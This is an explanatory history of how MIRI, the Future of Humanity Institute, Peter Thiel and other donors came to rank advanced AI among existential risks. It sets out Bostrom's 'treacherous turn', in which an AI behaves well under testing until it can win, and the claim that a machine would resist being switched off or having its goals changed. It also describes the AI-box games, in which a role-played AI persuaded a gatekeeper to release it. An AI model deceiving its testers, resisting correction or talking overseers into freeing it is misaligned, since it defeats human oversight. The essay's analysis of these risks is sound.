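# How risk organisations and philanthropists came to rank artificial general intelligence among the greatest existential risks

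## What does it mean to rank existential risks, and who does it?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Traditionally, separate groups of specialists studied these dangers, and few had reason to compare them. From about 2000, a few research institutes and the few wealthy donors behind them began to treat the dangers as a single subject. Some of these people came to believe that AI is the greatest of the dangers, or close to it. The meaning of such a ranking depends on what is being ranked and by what measure.

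### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning in a 2002 paper: a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, such as a billion deaths, from which humanity could still recover, though usage of this term varies a good deal. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early survey of the field, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) apply it to anything with the potential for death and destruction on a global scale. According to Baum's (2009) review of the book, their threshold is roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, with no upper limit. Both the 1918 influenza and human extinction would therefore qualify.

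If a war killed 90% of the people now alive, more than seven billion would die and roughly 800 million would survive, about as many as lived in the second half of the eighteenth century. If one counts only deaths, an event that killed everyone would be about a ninth worse. But the war's survivors could have children, rebuild their cities and perhaps carry on for a million years, while extinction would prevent any later generations from existing. Anyone who gives weight to those generations will think the gap between 90% and 100% far larger than the gap between 0% and 90%.

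Whether a disaster is existential depends on whether humanity recovers, as well as on how many people die. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) lists several cases in which humanity survives but the outcome may still be about as bad as extinction. In one, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime uses technology to control the whole world permanently. The war in the example above would therefore be an existential catastrophe if the 800 million never recovered, but nobody alive at the time could know whether they would. Greaves says of the totalitarian case that an observer just after the takeover could not be certain it was permanent. Any estimate of an existential risk therefore includes a guess about whether humanity would recover, as well as a guess about how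 likely the event is.

Deciding what counts as an existential risk also requires ethical judgement. Greaves argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that whatever replaces us shares the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She considers artificial intelligence one possible successor. Whether a machine takeover belongs on the list therefore depends partly on what the machines would be like.

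Not everyone accepts that early extinction would be so much worse than other disasters. It is an enormous loss on a "totalist" view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. That is less clear on a "person-affecting" view, which holds roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who give relieving suffering strong priority over happiness may not see extinction as an enormous loss either, and Greaves notes that some writers think it would be a net gain because of what humans do to other species. People who hold any of the last three views have less reason to treat extinction as uniquely bad, whatever the probabilities.

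### Why AI is on the list

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains, including social skill and strategic planning. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want.

The basic worry is older than any of the institutes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good, a statistician, called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need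 ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The worry is that it might not be docile. Humans dominate other animals because of their brains, and a superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage over humans. If its goals differed from theirs, it would also have a reason to stop them from switching it off or changing those goals, since either would keep it from achieving them. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a machine will have no desire to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in.

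Good was mostly hopeful. His paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He put the machine's value at a "megakeynes", a million times the £100 billion that another writer had estimated as the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world. He added that the value could turn out to be negative, and that the human race might become redundant. His argument also has a gap, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not establish that the improvements will continue or come quickly. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost, but he offers little support for that figure in the pages where he introduces the intelligence explosion.

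The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also began with hopes for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI, and only afterwards began to fear the result. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later restated Good's argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and gave the institute the new aim of reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

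### Different ways of ordering risks

People rank dangers when they have to choose between them, and much of the pressure to choose came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) opens with a list of the world's problems, from 750 million people living on less than $1.90 a day to more than 3,000 nuclear warheads on high alert. Nobody can work on all of them. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, although an effective altruist who gives everything to malaria prevention may have no opinion about the far future. Together, the two views push existential risks up the list, because under Bostrom's expected-value calculation even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction looks worth more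 than almost any other good deed.

Effective altruists commonly apply three tests to a cause: importance (how large the problem is), tractability (how far effort helps) and neglectedness (how little effort it gets already). The reference site Effective Altruism Concepts describes this as an informal framework and names the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours among its users. 80,000 Hours also has a formal version, in which the value of work on a problem is roughly the product of the three factors. With suitable definitions, the intermediate terms cancel:

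(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The bracketed terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. People often call a problem tractable when a given sum of money would solve a good part of it. On that loose definition, importance and tractability already yield the value of an extra dollar, so adding points for neglectedness counts the same thing twice. People mostly use the equation as a way of thinking. Very few try to solve it, according to *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things.

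People may rank risks by the value of an extra dollar spent on them, by probability, by severity, or by probability multiplied by severity, which is Baum's general definition of risk. These measures can produce completely different rankings. The figures below are imaginary, and the last column is based on the assumption that doubling spending on any of the four risks would reduce that risk by a tenth.

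| Imaginary risk | Chance that it happens this century | Chance of no recovery if it does | Existential risk (the product) | Yearly spending against it | Value of an extra dollar (war = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | $10 billion | 1 |
| Pathogen | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | $0.1 billion | 200 |
| New technology | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | $1 billion | 50 |
| Comet | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% | $0.1 billion | 9 |

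War is the most probable of the four dangers and the comet the most severe. The new technology carries the largest existential risk, and the pathogen is the best use of a donor's next dollar. Four people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still each put a different danger first. The ranking by the value of the next dollar is also the least stable. If spending on the pathogen rose to $0.5 billion, its score would fall to 40 and the new technology would take the lead, even though nobody had learnt anything new about either danger. So a donor may move money away from a risk without having lowered their estimate of it.

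A stated ranking is the order that a person or organisation gives in words or numbers. A ranking by spending is inferred from where a donor's money or an institute's staff time goes. A donor who calls AI the greatest danger but pays for other things may not mean it, but there are other possible explanations. Vaccine research costs far more than philosophy, so a donor may spend more on biology even if they fear AI more. They may also find few people worth funding in the field that worries them most. The budget of an institute that studies only one risk reveals very little about how it ranks that risk against others, just as a cancer charity's spending doesn't imply that it considers cancer worse than heart disease.

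### The main bodies and donors

Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 survey had thirteen chapters on particular risks, one of which covered AI. Baum welcomed its inclusion and grouped AI with nanotechnology as an "exotic" risk that lacked strong institutional research support. He also explained that such different dangers belonged in one book because people can consider which is most pressing only if they study several together. The people and organisations in the table below did most to supply the missing support for work on AI, although only MIRI works solely on that subject. The last column describes the range of their interests, not which risk they put first.

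| Body or donor | Founded | Founders or background | Present status | Is AI the only subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Active in Berkeley, California; since 2023 its priority has been policy and public communication | Yes |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | The University of Oxford closed it in April 2024 | No, one of several |
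| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Active at the University of Cambridge | No, one of several |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre | Active in the United States and Europe | No, but it is the main one |
| Open Philanthropy | 2014, out of GiveWell | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell | Active under the name Coefficient Giving | No, one of several |
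| Jaan Tallinn | Individual donor | Co-founder of Skype | Active; also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic | No, one of several |
| Peter Thiel | Individual donor | Co-founder of PayPal; funded MIRI's Singularity Summit, a conference that began in 2006 | Active as an investor | No, one of several |

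## Why did Peter Thiel fund early work on AI risk, and did he rank AI first?

Peter Thiel was the best-known early donor to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He is not known to have said that he funded work on the dangers of AI because he thought AI the greatest danger. In 2009 he said at the institute's own conference that he was more worried about advanced AI arriving too late. In interviews and lectures in 2025 and 2026, he ranked AI below two other dangers, technological stagnation and a world government that people accept because they fear catastrophe.

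### How the institute changed its aim

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build an advanced AI. Until 2006 its official purpose, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the institute began work on its own programming language for AI, Flare, which it abandoned two years later.

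Sometime between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. On this view, intelligence helps a system reach its goals but does not determine them, so a machine with the wrong goals could destroy people without any ill will towards them. Anna Salamon, a fellow of the institute, told its 2009 conference that such a machine might get rid of humans because the matter in their bodies would serve its purposes better if rearranged. According to *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Reason magazine's report on the conference, she also said that controlling an intelligence explosion once it had started would be like putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb.

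If she was right, the builders have to get the machine's goals right before they switch it on. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design an AI that would keep its friendly goals while it improved itself. He also tested the obvious alternative of confining the machine to a sealed computer. In his "AI box" experiments, he played the machine and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could release it or refuse. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in March 2002, and persuaded another volunteer in July. Two games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they make it harder to assume that a gatekeeper would keep refusing.

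When Thiel arrived, the institute feared advanced AI but still hoped to create it. It reasoned that if somebody was going to build a superintelligence anyway, careful people should build a friendly one first. Its stated mission changed only gradually. In 2007 the aim was to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. By 2010 the mission also included improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In January 2013 the institute took its present name and dropped the word "singularity", but its new mission statement still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". It did not announce until January 2024 that it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems.

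### What Thiel gave

From December 2005 to February 2006, Thiel led a fundraising drive that matched donations up to a total of $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006. Both facts come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary source, because the institute's own donor list gives totals without dates.

A larger drive followed in May 2007, with $400,000 in matching funds. It is unclear how much of this came from Thiel. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post from the time on the blog Fight Aging!, says he funded the whole match, while *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on Live Forever Club, a website for longevity enthusiasts, says he funded half. The lower figure is more plausible because the institute thanked its "matching fund donors", in the plural, in its appeal.

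The total is better documented. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 among past contributors, meaning donors who gave less than $500 in the previous five years. The foundation's total is almost the same as Jaan Tallinn's $1,631,447 and about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million. Thiel's support mattered because it came early, when few other rich people were interested.

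In 2006 Thiel pledged a $3.5 million matching grant to the Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing, more than twice what the institute has received from his foundation in its entire history. This counts against inferring from his donations that he put AI first, although research on ageing may simply cost more.

Thiel also helped to create an audience for the subject. According to MIRI's page *Singularity Summit*, he founded the annual conference of that name in 2006 with MIRI and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. "Singularity" here means the creation of intelligence greater than any human's, after which, the theory goes, nobody can foresee what will happen. At the first Summit, at Stanford University, Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks and Yudkowsky on the importance of an intelligence explosion. Thiel helped to introduce it and gave talks in 2007, 2009 and 2011, mostly about economics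 and finance. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, estimated that year's audience at about 600, and it grew to about 900 in 2009. MIRI sold the Summit to Singularity University, an organisation in California, in December 2012.

### The investment in DeepMind

The Summit also led Thiel to invest in a company trying to build AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the London company DeepMind, spoke there in August 2010. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and had prepared for a year to meet him. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, two pieces worth the same but with different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day.

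Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, invested in DeepMind. Business Insider India (2023), in *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding*, cites the New York Times in putting the investment at about $2.25 million, while Mallaby, in an interview with Ferriss (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, puts it at $2 million for half the company. Mallaby gives most of the credit to Thiel's partner Luke Nosek. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. Other partners wanted to know what product DeepMind would sell, and by the third round the firm was still investing but had withdrawn from leading. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for $650 million by Mallaby's account.

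On either figure, Founders Fund put more into DeepMind in a single round than the Thiel Foundation has ever given to the institute. The two sums do not measure the same kind of commitment, because an investment may earn a profit. Still, the investment is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI was the greatest threat to humanity, unless Thiel thought DeepMind was safer than whoever might otherwise build it first. The founders did take the danger seriously. In a 2009 talk, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and warned that it might be a threat. But there is no sign that Thiel invested because of their concern. He told Mallaby that he was struck by Hassabis's single-minded wish to build AGI, a trait that investors value because such founders do not give up.

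### What he thought he was paying for

The best evidence of Thiel's motives at the time is Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview from the September 2007 Summit. He described the institute as very clever people working on an important problem. He liked to give to causes that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for, especially work that would take 20 to 40 years. He thought such work was too long-term for companies and too unconventional for governments and universities. The institute was one example, and research on radical life extension was another. His reasoning was close to the test that effective altruists later called neglectedness, but he did not claim that the institute's problem was also the largest of all.

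Thiel declined to say that a singularity would happen. He thought nobody could put a probability on such an event, just as nobody could have put one on a communist revolution in the early twentieth century, though people would have been wise to worry about it. He thought a singularity might come from computers, biotechnology or changes to the human brain, and that AI might be delayed by centuries if computer chips stopped improving. These views suggest that he did not consider AI the most urgent danger, but he did think the possibility of a singularity was strange and important, and that work on it was badly underfunded.

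Thiel also opposed a proposal by Bill Joy, a former chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, that humanity give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel accepted that there were dangers but thought the proposal would bring about the future Joy feared, because virtuous people would stop and evil ones would carry on. He said free countries should "hit the accelerator really hard". While he was funding an institute concerned with making AI safe, he worried that regulation would delay the technology.

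Two years later he came close to giving a ranking. At the October 2009 Summit in New York, he began his talk by asking the audience to show by raised hands which of seven scenarios worried them most. Reporters from Reason and The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, each estimated the results.

| Scenario | Estimate by Reason | Estimate by The New Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity happens and robots kill everyone | 5% | 10% |
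| Terrorists release an engineered disease | 30% | 30% |
| Tiny self-copying machines consume all living matter | 5% | None given |
| A war between Israel and Iran goes global | 25% | 20% |
| A totalitarian state takes over the world | 10% | 15% |
| Runaway global warming | 5% | None given |
| The singularity takes too long to happen | 30% | 30% |

The estimates are rough, and the first column adds up to 110%, but by every estimate at most a tenth of the audience chose the robots, even though the conference was run by the one institute devoted to that danger. Three times as many were worried about a delay. Thiel sided with them. He said a good singularity was "the most important social, political, economic, and technological issue" of the day, and he worried that it would come too late. That is the closest he is known to have come to ranking AI first, and he ranked it as a hope rather than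 a danger.

His reasons were economic. In his view, all credit is a claim on future growth, so a society that has borrowed heavily and then stops growing cannot pay its debts. Without rapid technological progress, Americans might have to save 40% of their incomes and work until they were 80. When the reporter from The New Atlantis asked what would happen if growth eventually reached a limit anyway, Thiel replied that people would have to deal with that when it came. By this field's definitions, a long depression is at most a global catastrophic risk. Thiel ranked stagnation above extinction by machine without explaining why a disaster people could recover from should worry them more, though he may have thought machines very unlikely to cause extinction.

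A later answer supports that reading. After a lecture on his book *Zero to One*, somebody asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk, his former colleague at PayPal. He said he favoured technology in all its forms, but that general AI would be very strange, like aliens landing on the planet, and more a political question than an economic one. The person who posted the transcript, under the title *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, took him to mean that the problem was real, but that he was less worried than Musk because he thought AGI was very distant.

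### How he fell out with the institute

Thiel was still in touch with this circle in 2013, when he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit, according to *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a transcript, with an introduction, of a 2024 podcast. According to later press reports, he claimed that he had believed the institute was building an AGI, and that around 2015 it turned from transhumanism, the wish to improve human beings through technology, to Luddism. He had made the remark about Luddites by January 2023, in a talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society. New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes part of that talk.

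In that talk he recalled that around 2003 people in the field thought a machine as clever as a human would be dangerous and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly, but their outlook was still "positive utopian". He thought the institute wanted to go faster, with a little care. When he met its people again around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI forward and reminded him of "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He felt that they now wanted to slow the technology down. He saw confirmation in Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity", in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

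The passage does not include the claim about building an AGI, but the institute's own statements make such a belief reasonable. Its mission in 2006 was to create an AI, and Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), a notice of that year's fundraising drive, describes a programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems" with the money. Thiel could fairly say that he had funded an organisation to build AI and that it had become a critic of AI instead.

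His account is less fair if it implies that the fear was new. Yudkowsky had been writing about unfriendly AI since at least 2001, and Salamon gave her warning about the atomic bomb at the same Summit where Thiel complained of delay. The remedy had changed. While the institute thought it could make an AI safe, its fear was a reason to work faster, and Thiel could support the institute without sharing that fear. Once Yudkowsky lost hope of solving the problem in time, he took the danger as a reason to stop everyone from building advanced AI.

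### The case against world government

Thiel's objection to stopping AI development goes back to his 2007 interview. He argued that a ban in the United States alone would achieve little because the Chinese military or a terrorist group might build the technology instead. A ban would have to cover the whole world, and he thought only "a totalitarian world-state" could enforce one. As a schoolboy during the Cold War, he had read Solzhenitsyn on the Soviet labour camps, and he told Reason that the totalitarian disasters of the twentieth century had shaped his politics.

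Under most tyrannies, people had some chance of escaping to a neighbouring country, and rival states had some chance of outlasting the regime. A world government would have no neighbours, and even another planet might be no refuge from it. Thiel believes that Musk gave up on Mars as a political project in 2024 because he had decided that the American government and its "woke A.I." would follow him there, according to an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn't Understand His Own Robot Revolution*. People might also willingly give a world government the powers it needed if they believed the alternative was extinction. In January 2023 Thiel said that people should fear the Antichrist, by whom he means a ruler of the whole world, more than Armageddon.

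This is a serious argument even for someone who cares only about existential risk, because a permanent world tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 1% but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 1% to 6%. The combined risk would be about 7% with the ban and 6% without it, so the ban would do more harm than good. Stagnation would add to the harm. However, Thiel has offered no such figures, and if the ban raised the risk of tyranny by only one percentage point, the same reasoning would favour the ban.

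People who favour international control reply that a treaty does not require a world government. Mallaby made this case to Ferriss using the example of nuclear weapons. In 1956 governments agreed to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear power if they let inspectors check that they were not making bombs. The Soviet Union signed while it was America's bitter enemy, and no world government resulted. Mallaby believes China would consider a similar treaty for AI. Former Biden administration officials had told him that the Chinese did not care about safety, but when he visited in March 2026, people in universities and companies there raised the subject unprompted.

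His proposal is much narrower than MIRI's. It would keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, chiefly by restricting "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The United States and China would keep their most powerful systems and rely on deterrence to prevent a war between them. If the danger is that a superintelligence escapes its makers' control, a treaty that lets the two leading countries keep building does not protect against it. MIRI wants those two countries to stop as well, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty never effectively required the nuclear powers to do.

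How oppressive a full halt would have to be depends on how easy the forbidden system is to build. While building it takes an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. If better chips and methods eventually allow a small company to build it with ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to watch far more people, and the regime would begin to look like the one Thiel fears. A treaty of limited reach is therefore a good answer to him while advanced AI remains expensive to build, but it may not be a permanent one.

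Thiel's alternative of accelerating could also end with one government or company dominating the world, if the head of one AI laboratory is right. Mallaby told Ferriss that this person expects models to be writing their own successors by 2028 and believes that whoever gets there first will have won the race for good. Mallaby doubts that the win would be permanent, since a country would still need years to put such a system to use across its economy and army. But he concedes that a government could use its lead at once to break into a rival's computer networks and gain the power to disable them. Thiel would presumably answer that a free country would use such power better than a tyranny would, but he learned from Tolkien's novels, which he names among his early influences, that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

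## How did AI become the main subject of the Future of Humanity Institute?

AI became the main subject of the Future of Humanity Institute between about 2009 and 2014. Nick Bostrom had founded the institute at Oxford in 2005, and when he spoke at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, it was working mainly on the ethics of making people cleverer. The change began when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing grew too long for the book, several years before donors gave the institute large sums for work on AI.

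### Where AI stood in 2002

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that gave existential risk its standard meaning, listed eleven kinds of sudden disaster that could end intelligent life on Earth. Bostrom tried to rank them "roughly in order of how probable they are", though he meant the order mainly to start a discussion. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. An engineered virus came fifth, an asteroid or comet tenth, and runaway global warming last.

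The list may understate how much AI worried Bostrom, because it covered only sudden extinction. He had a separate list of futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what it could have. The first entry was a human mind that is copied into a computer, makes itself superhumanly intelligent and takes over. A flawed superintelligence came second. A repressive world government, which he thought might get its power by controlling the first superintelligence, came third. AI might well rank first overall if all the entries involving thinking machines were combined, but Bostrom gave no figure for any single danger. He said only that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of some kind below 25%.

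He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that once they had it, it could help them with other dangers, for example by speeding up the invention of defences against nanotechnology. Getting nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. In 2002 he feared both that superintelligence would turn out badly and that it would arrive late, and his practical advice was similar to what Thiel told the Summit seven years later.

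### Martin's money and the early years

The institute owed its existence to James Martin, who had grown rich in information technology and thought the twenty-first century would determine whether humanity thrived or failed. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a small part of the gift funded Bostrom's institute, paying for a few people for three years.

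The fullest history of the institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of its researchers. Sandberg warns that his account is neither complete nor unbiased, but he reproduces enough old documents to show how the institute described itself at the time. On its website in October 2005, the institute promised to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition", and its stated aim did not mention AI. Its first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union money, was about human enhancement. Sandberg and his colleagues wrote on subjects such as the ethics of altering memory and of using drugs to strengthen a marriage.

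Sandberg writes that AI was a major focus of the institute from its earliest days, but also that it was not yet a core part of its academic research before about 2010. Both are probably true, with members talking about AI far more than they published on it. Before the institute existed, Bostrom had estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. But at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where it also surveyed participants' risk estimates, AI was only one of several topics, and Yudkowsky was one of many speakers.

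### The chapter that outgrew its book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI soon grew too long, because the problem was deeper than he had expected, and it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, which Sandberg treats as the start of its change of direction. Bostrom's colleagues passed round an early draft, and Demis Hassabis spoke, five months after meeting Thiel at the Summit. The institute then hired its first technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

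Ough connects the shift with the end of an "AI winter", a period when the field made little progress. That may have encouraged the institute, but Bostrom already had a draft by January 2011, before most of the decade's surprising advances in machine learning. Those advances made the choice look better afterwards, but Bostrom had changed his mind because of an argument, which nobody could yet check against a machine close to the kind it described.

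The institute's choice of AI depended on more than how likely its members thought an AI catastrophe was. They dropped enhancement partly because it seemed less important than AI, and partly because academics had settled into fixed positions on it, so another paper would change little. From the beginning Bostrom had said he would choose questions on which new insights would do the most good. By 2016 the institute's website listed three conditions for taking up a question: it had to be critically important, others had to be unduly neglecting it, and the researchers needed some idea of how to answer it. These are almost exactly the effective altruists' three tests. Since only the first concerns importance, the choice of AI does not show that the institute ranked it as the greatest danger. Sandberg claims only that AI was one of the risks that most concerned its members.

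### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's argument starts from Yudkowsky's earlier conclusion that intelligence does not determine goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, which predates the book, somebody tells a powerful, self-improving machine to raise a paperclip factory's output, and it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The machine understands that nobody wanted this, but it has no reason to care.

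Bostrom also argues that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips, prove theorems or cure cancer, it will usually do better if it protects itself and its goal, becomes more intelligent and acquires more energy and materials. People need energy and materials too, so the machine's makers cannot avoid a conflict just by choosing a goal that sounds harmless.

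Engineers normally build something, test it and correct its faults. Bostrom thinks this may fail with a superintelligence. While a machine is weaker than its makers, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because they would alter it if it behaved badly. A dangerous machine would therefore pass the same tests as a safe one and reveal itself only when it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". If its abilities had grown quickly, no rival machine would be strong enough to stop it, and its makers would get no second attempt. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg so that they can raise a servant. One suggests learning to tame owls first, but the others decide to get the egg and worry about taming later.

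On this argument, AI differs in kind from the other dangers on Bostrom's 2002 list because a hostile superintelligence would plan better than its opponents and need not care whether any human survived. An asteroid does not respond to attempts to deflect it, and a virus may evolve to escape a vaccine but does not plan ahead. Nuclear war does involve enemies who plan, but they generally want to live, which is why deterrence can work. AI is also the only danger on the list that might remove most of the others if it went well.

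These arguments don't show that an AI catastrophe is probable. That a clever machine could have terrible goals doesn't mean engineers are likely to build one, and the claim that there is only one chance is much weaker if abilities grow slowly enough for people to learn from small failures. One of the best-known objections came from inside the institute. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies would have little need for a single machine with goals of its own, because they could get most of the benefits from many separate AI services, each doing a limited job. Seth Baum, who had reviewed Bostrom's 2008 survey, similarly told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems, not one that breaks out and takes over, but that the technology might change direction again and make Bostrom's picture look right.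 Drexler's objection is weaker if companies build systems that pursue long tasks by themselves, since these are closer to Bostrom's machine than to Drexler's services.

Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, rejects sorting existential risks into separate categories. She would look instead at the institutions and incentives that raise overall risk. If reckless competition between states and companies makes both pandemics and AI more dangerous, asking which is worse may distract people from the common cause. The institute's usual answer was that a small group of researchers could not expect quick results from work on such broad causes. This is a reasonable defence of its choice of work, but it does not show that separate categories are the right way to understand the risks.

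### Did the money follow the idea?

In its first decade, the institute could not always work on what it thought most important. One member complained online that a lack of private donations forced it to seek academic grants, which required less relevant work. He feared that donors would then hold that work against it. Sandberg gives these figures for the main sources of funding.

| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
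|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's first grant and its extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | General |
| Second grant from Martin's school at Oxford | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Errors shared across insurers' risk models |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million | Various |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI safety |
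| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million | General |

The order of events suggests that donors did not pay the institute to worry about AI. When it changed direction in 2011, most of its money came from Martin's school, which had much wider interests, and some of the institute's staff studied insurance for several years afterwards. A few early private donors may have cared about AI in particular, and one programme on AI safety was named after the investor Alexander Tamas, but their gifts were small by comparison.

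Money for AI work came after *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Musk became a donor. The 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private individuals together had given up to 2016. The institute's interest in AI predated this money, but donors who already took the danger seriously decided how large the work became. The staff grew to about 40. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, because technical safety methods would be useless if developers in a hurry did not adopt them. The programme became the largest team. AI was never the only subject, and the institute also used its new freedom to build a group on biological risks.

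Some of the people who went on to build AI also admired the book. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks. Ough raises the possibility that such people would have been slower to see the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Nobody can say how much difference this made, but by the institute's own standards, an assessment of its work should include this possible effect.

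### Why Oxford closed it

The institute lost a long dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, so it never spent much of the 2018 grant. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford said publicly only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. According to Bostrom, officials told him that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

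The staff blamed bureaucracy. By their count, they once had to read or write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. Some also blamed the institute itself. Sandberg admits that it invested too little in university politics, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom's management in his 2021 resignation letter. Bostrom told the journalist Ough, for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

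In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email from 1996 in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. He says the university told him that the email played no part in the institute's closure. Oxford has not contradicted him, though the affair is unlikely to have helped the institute's standing.

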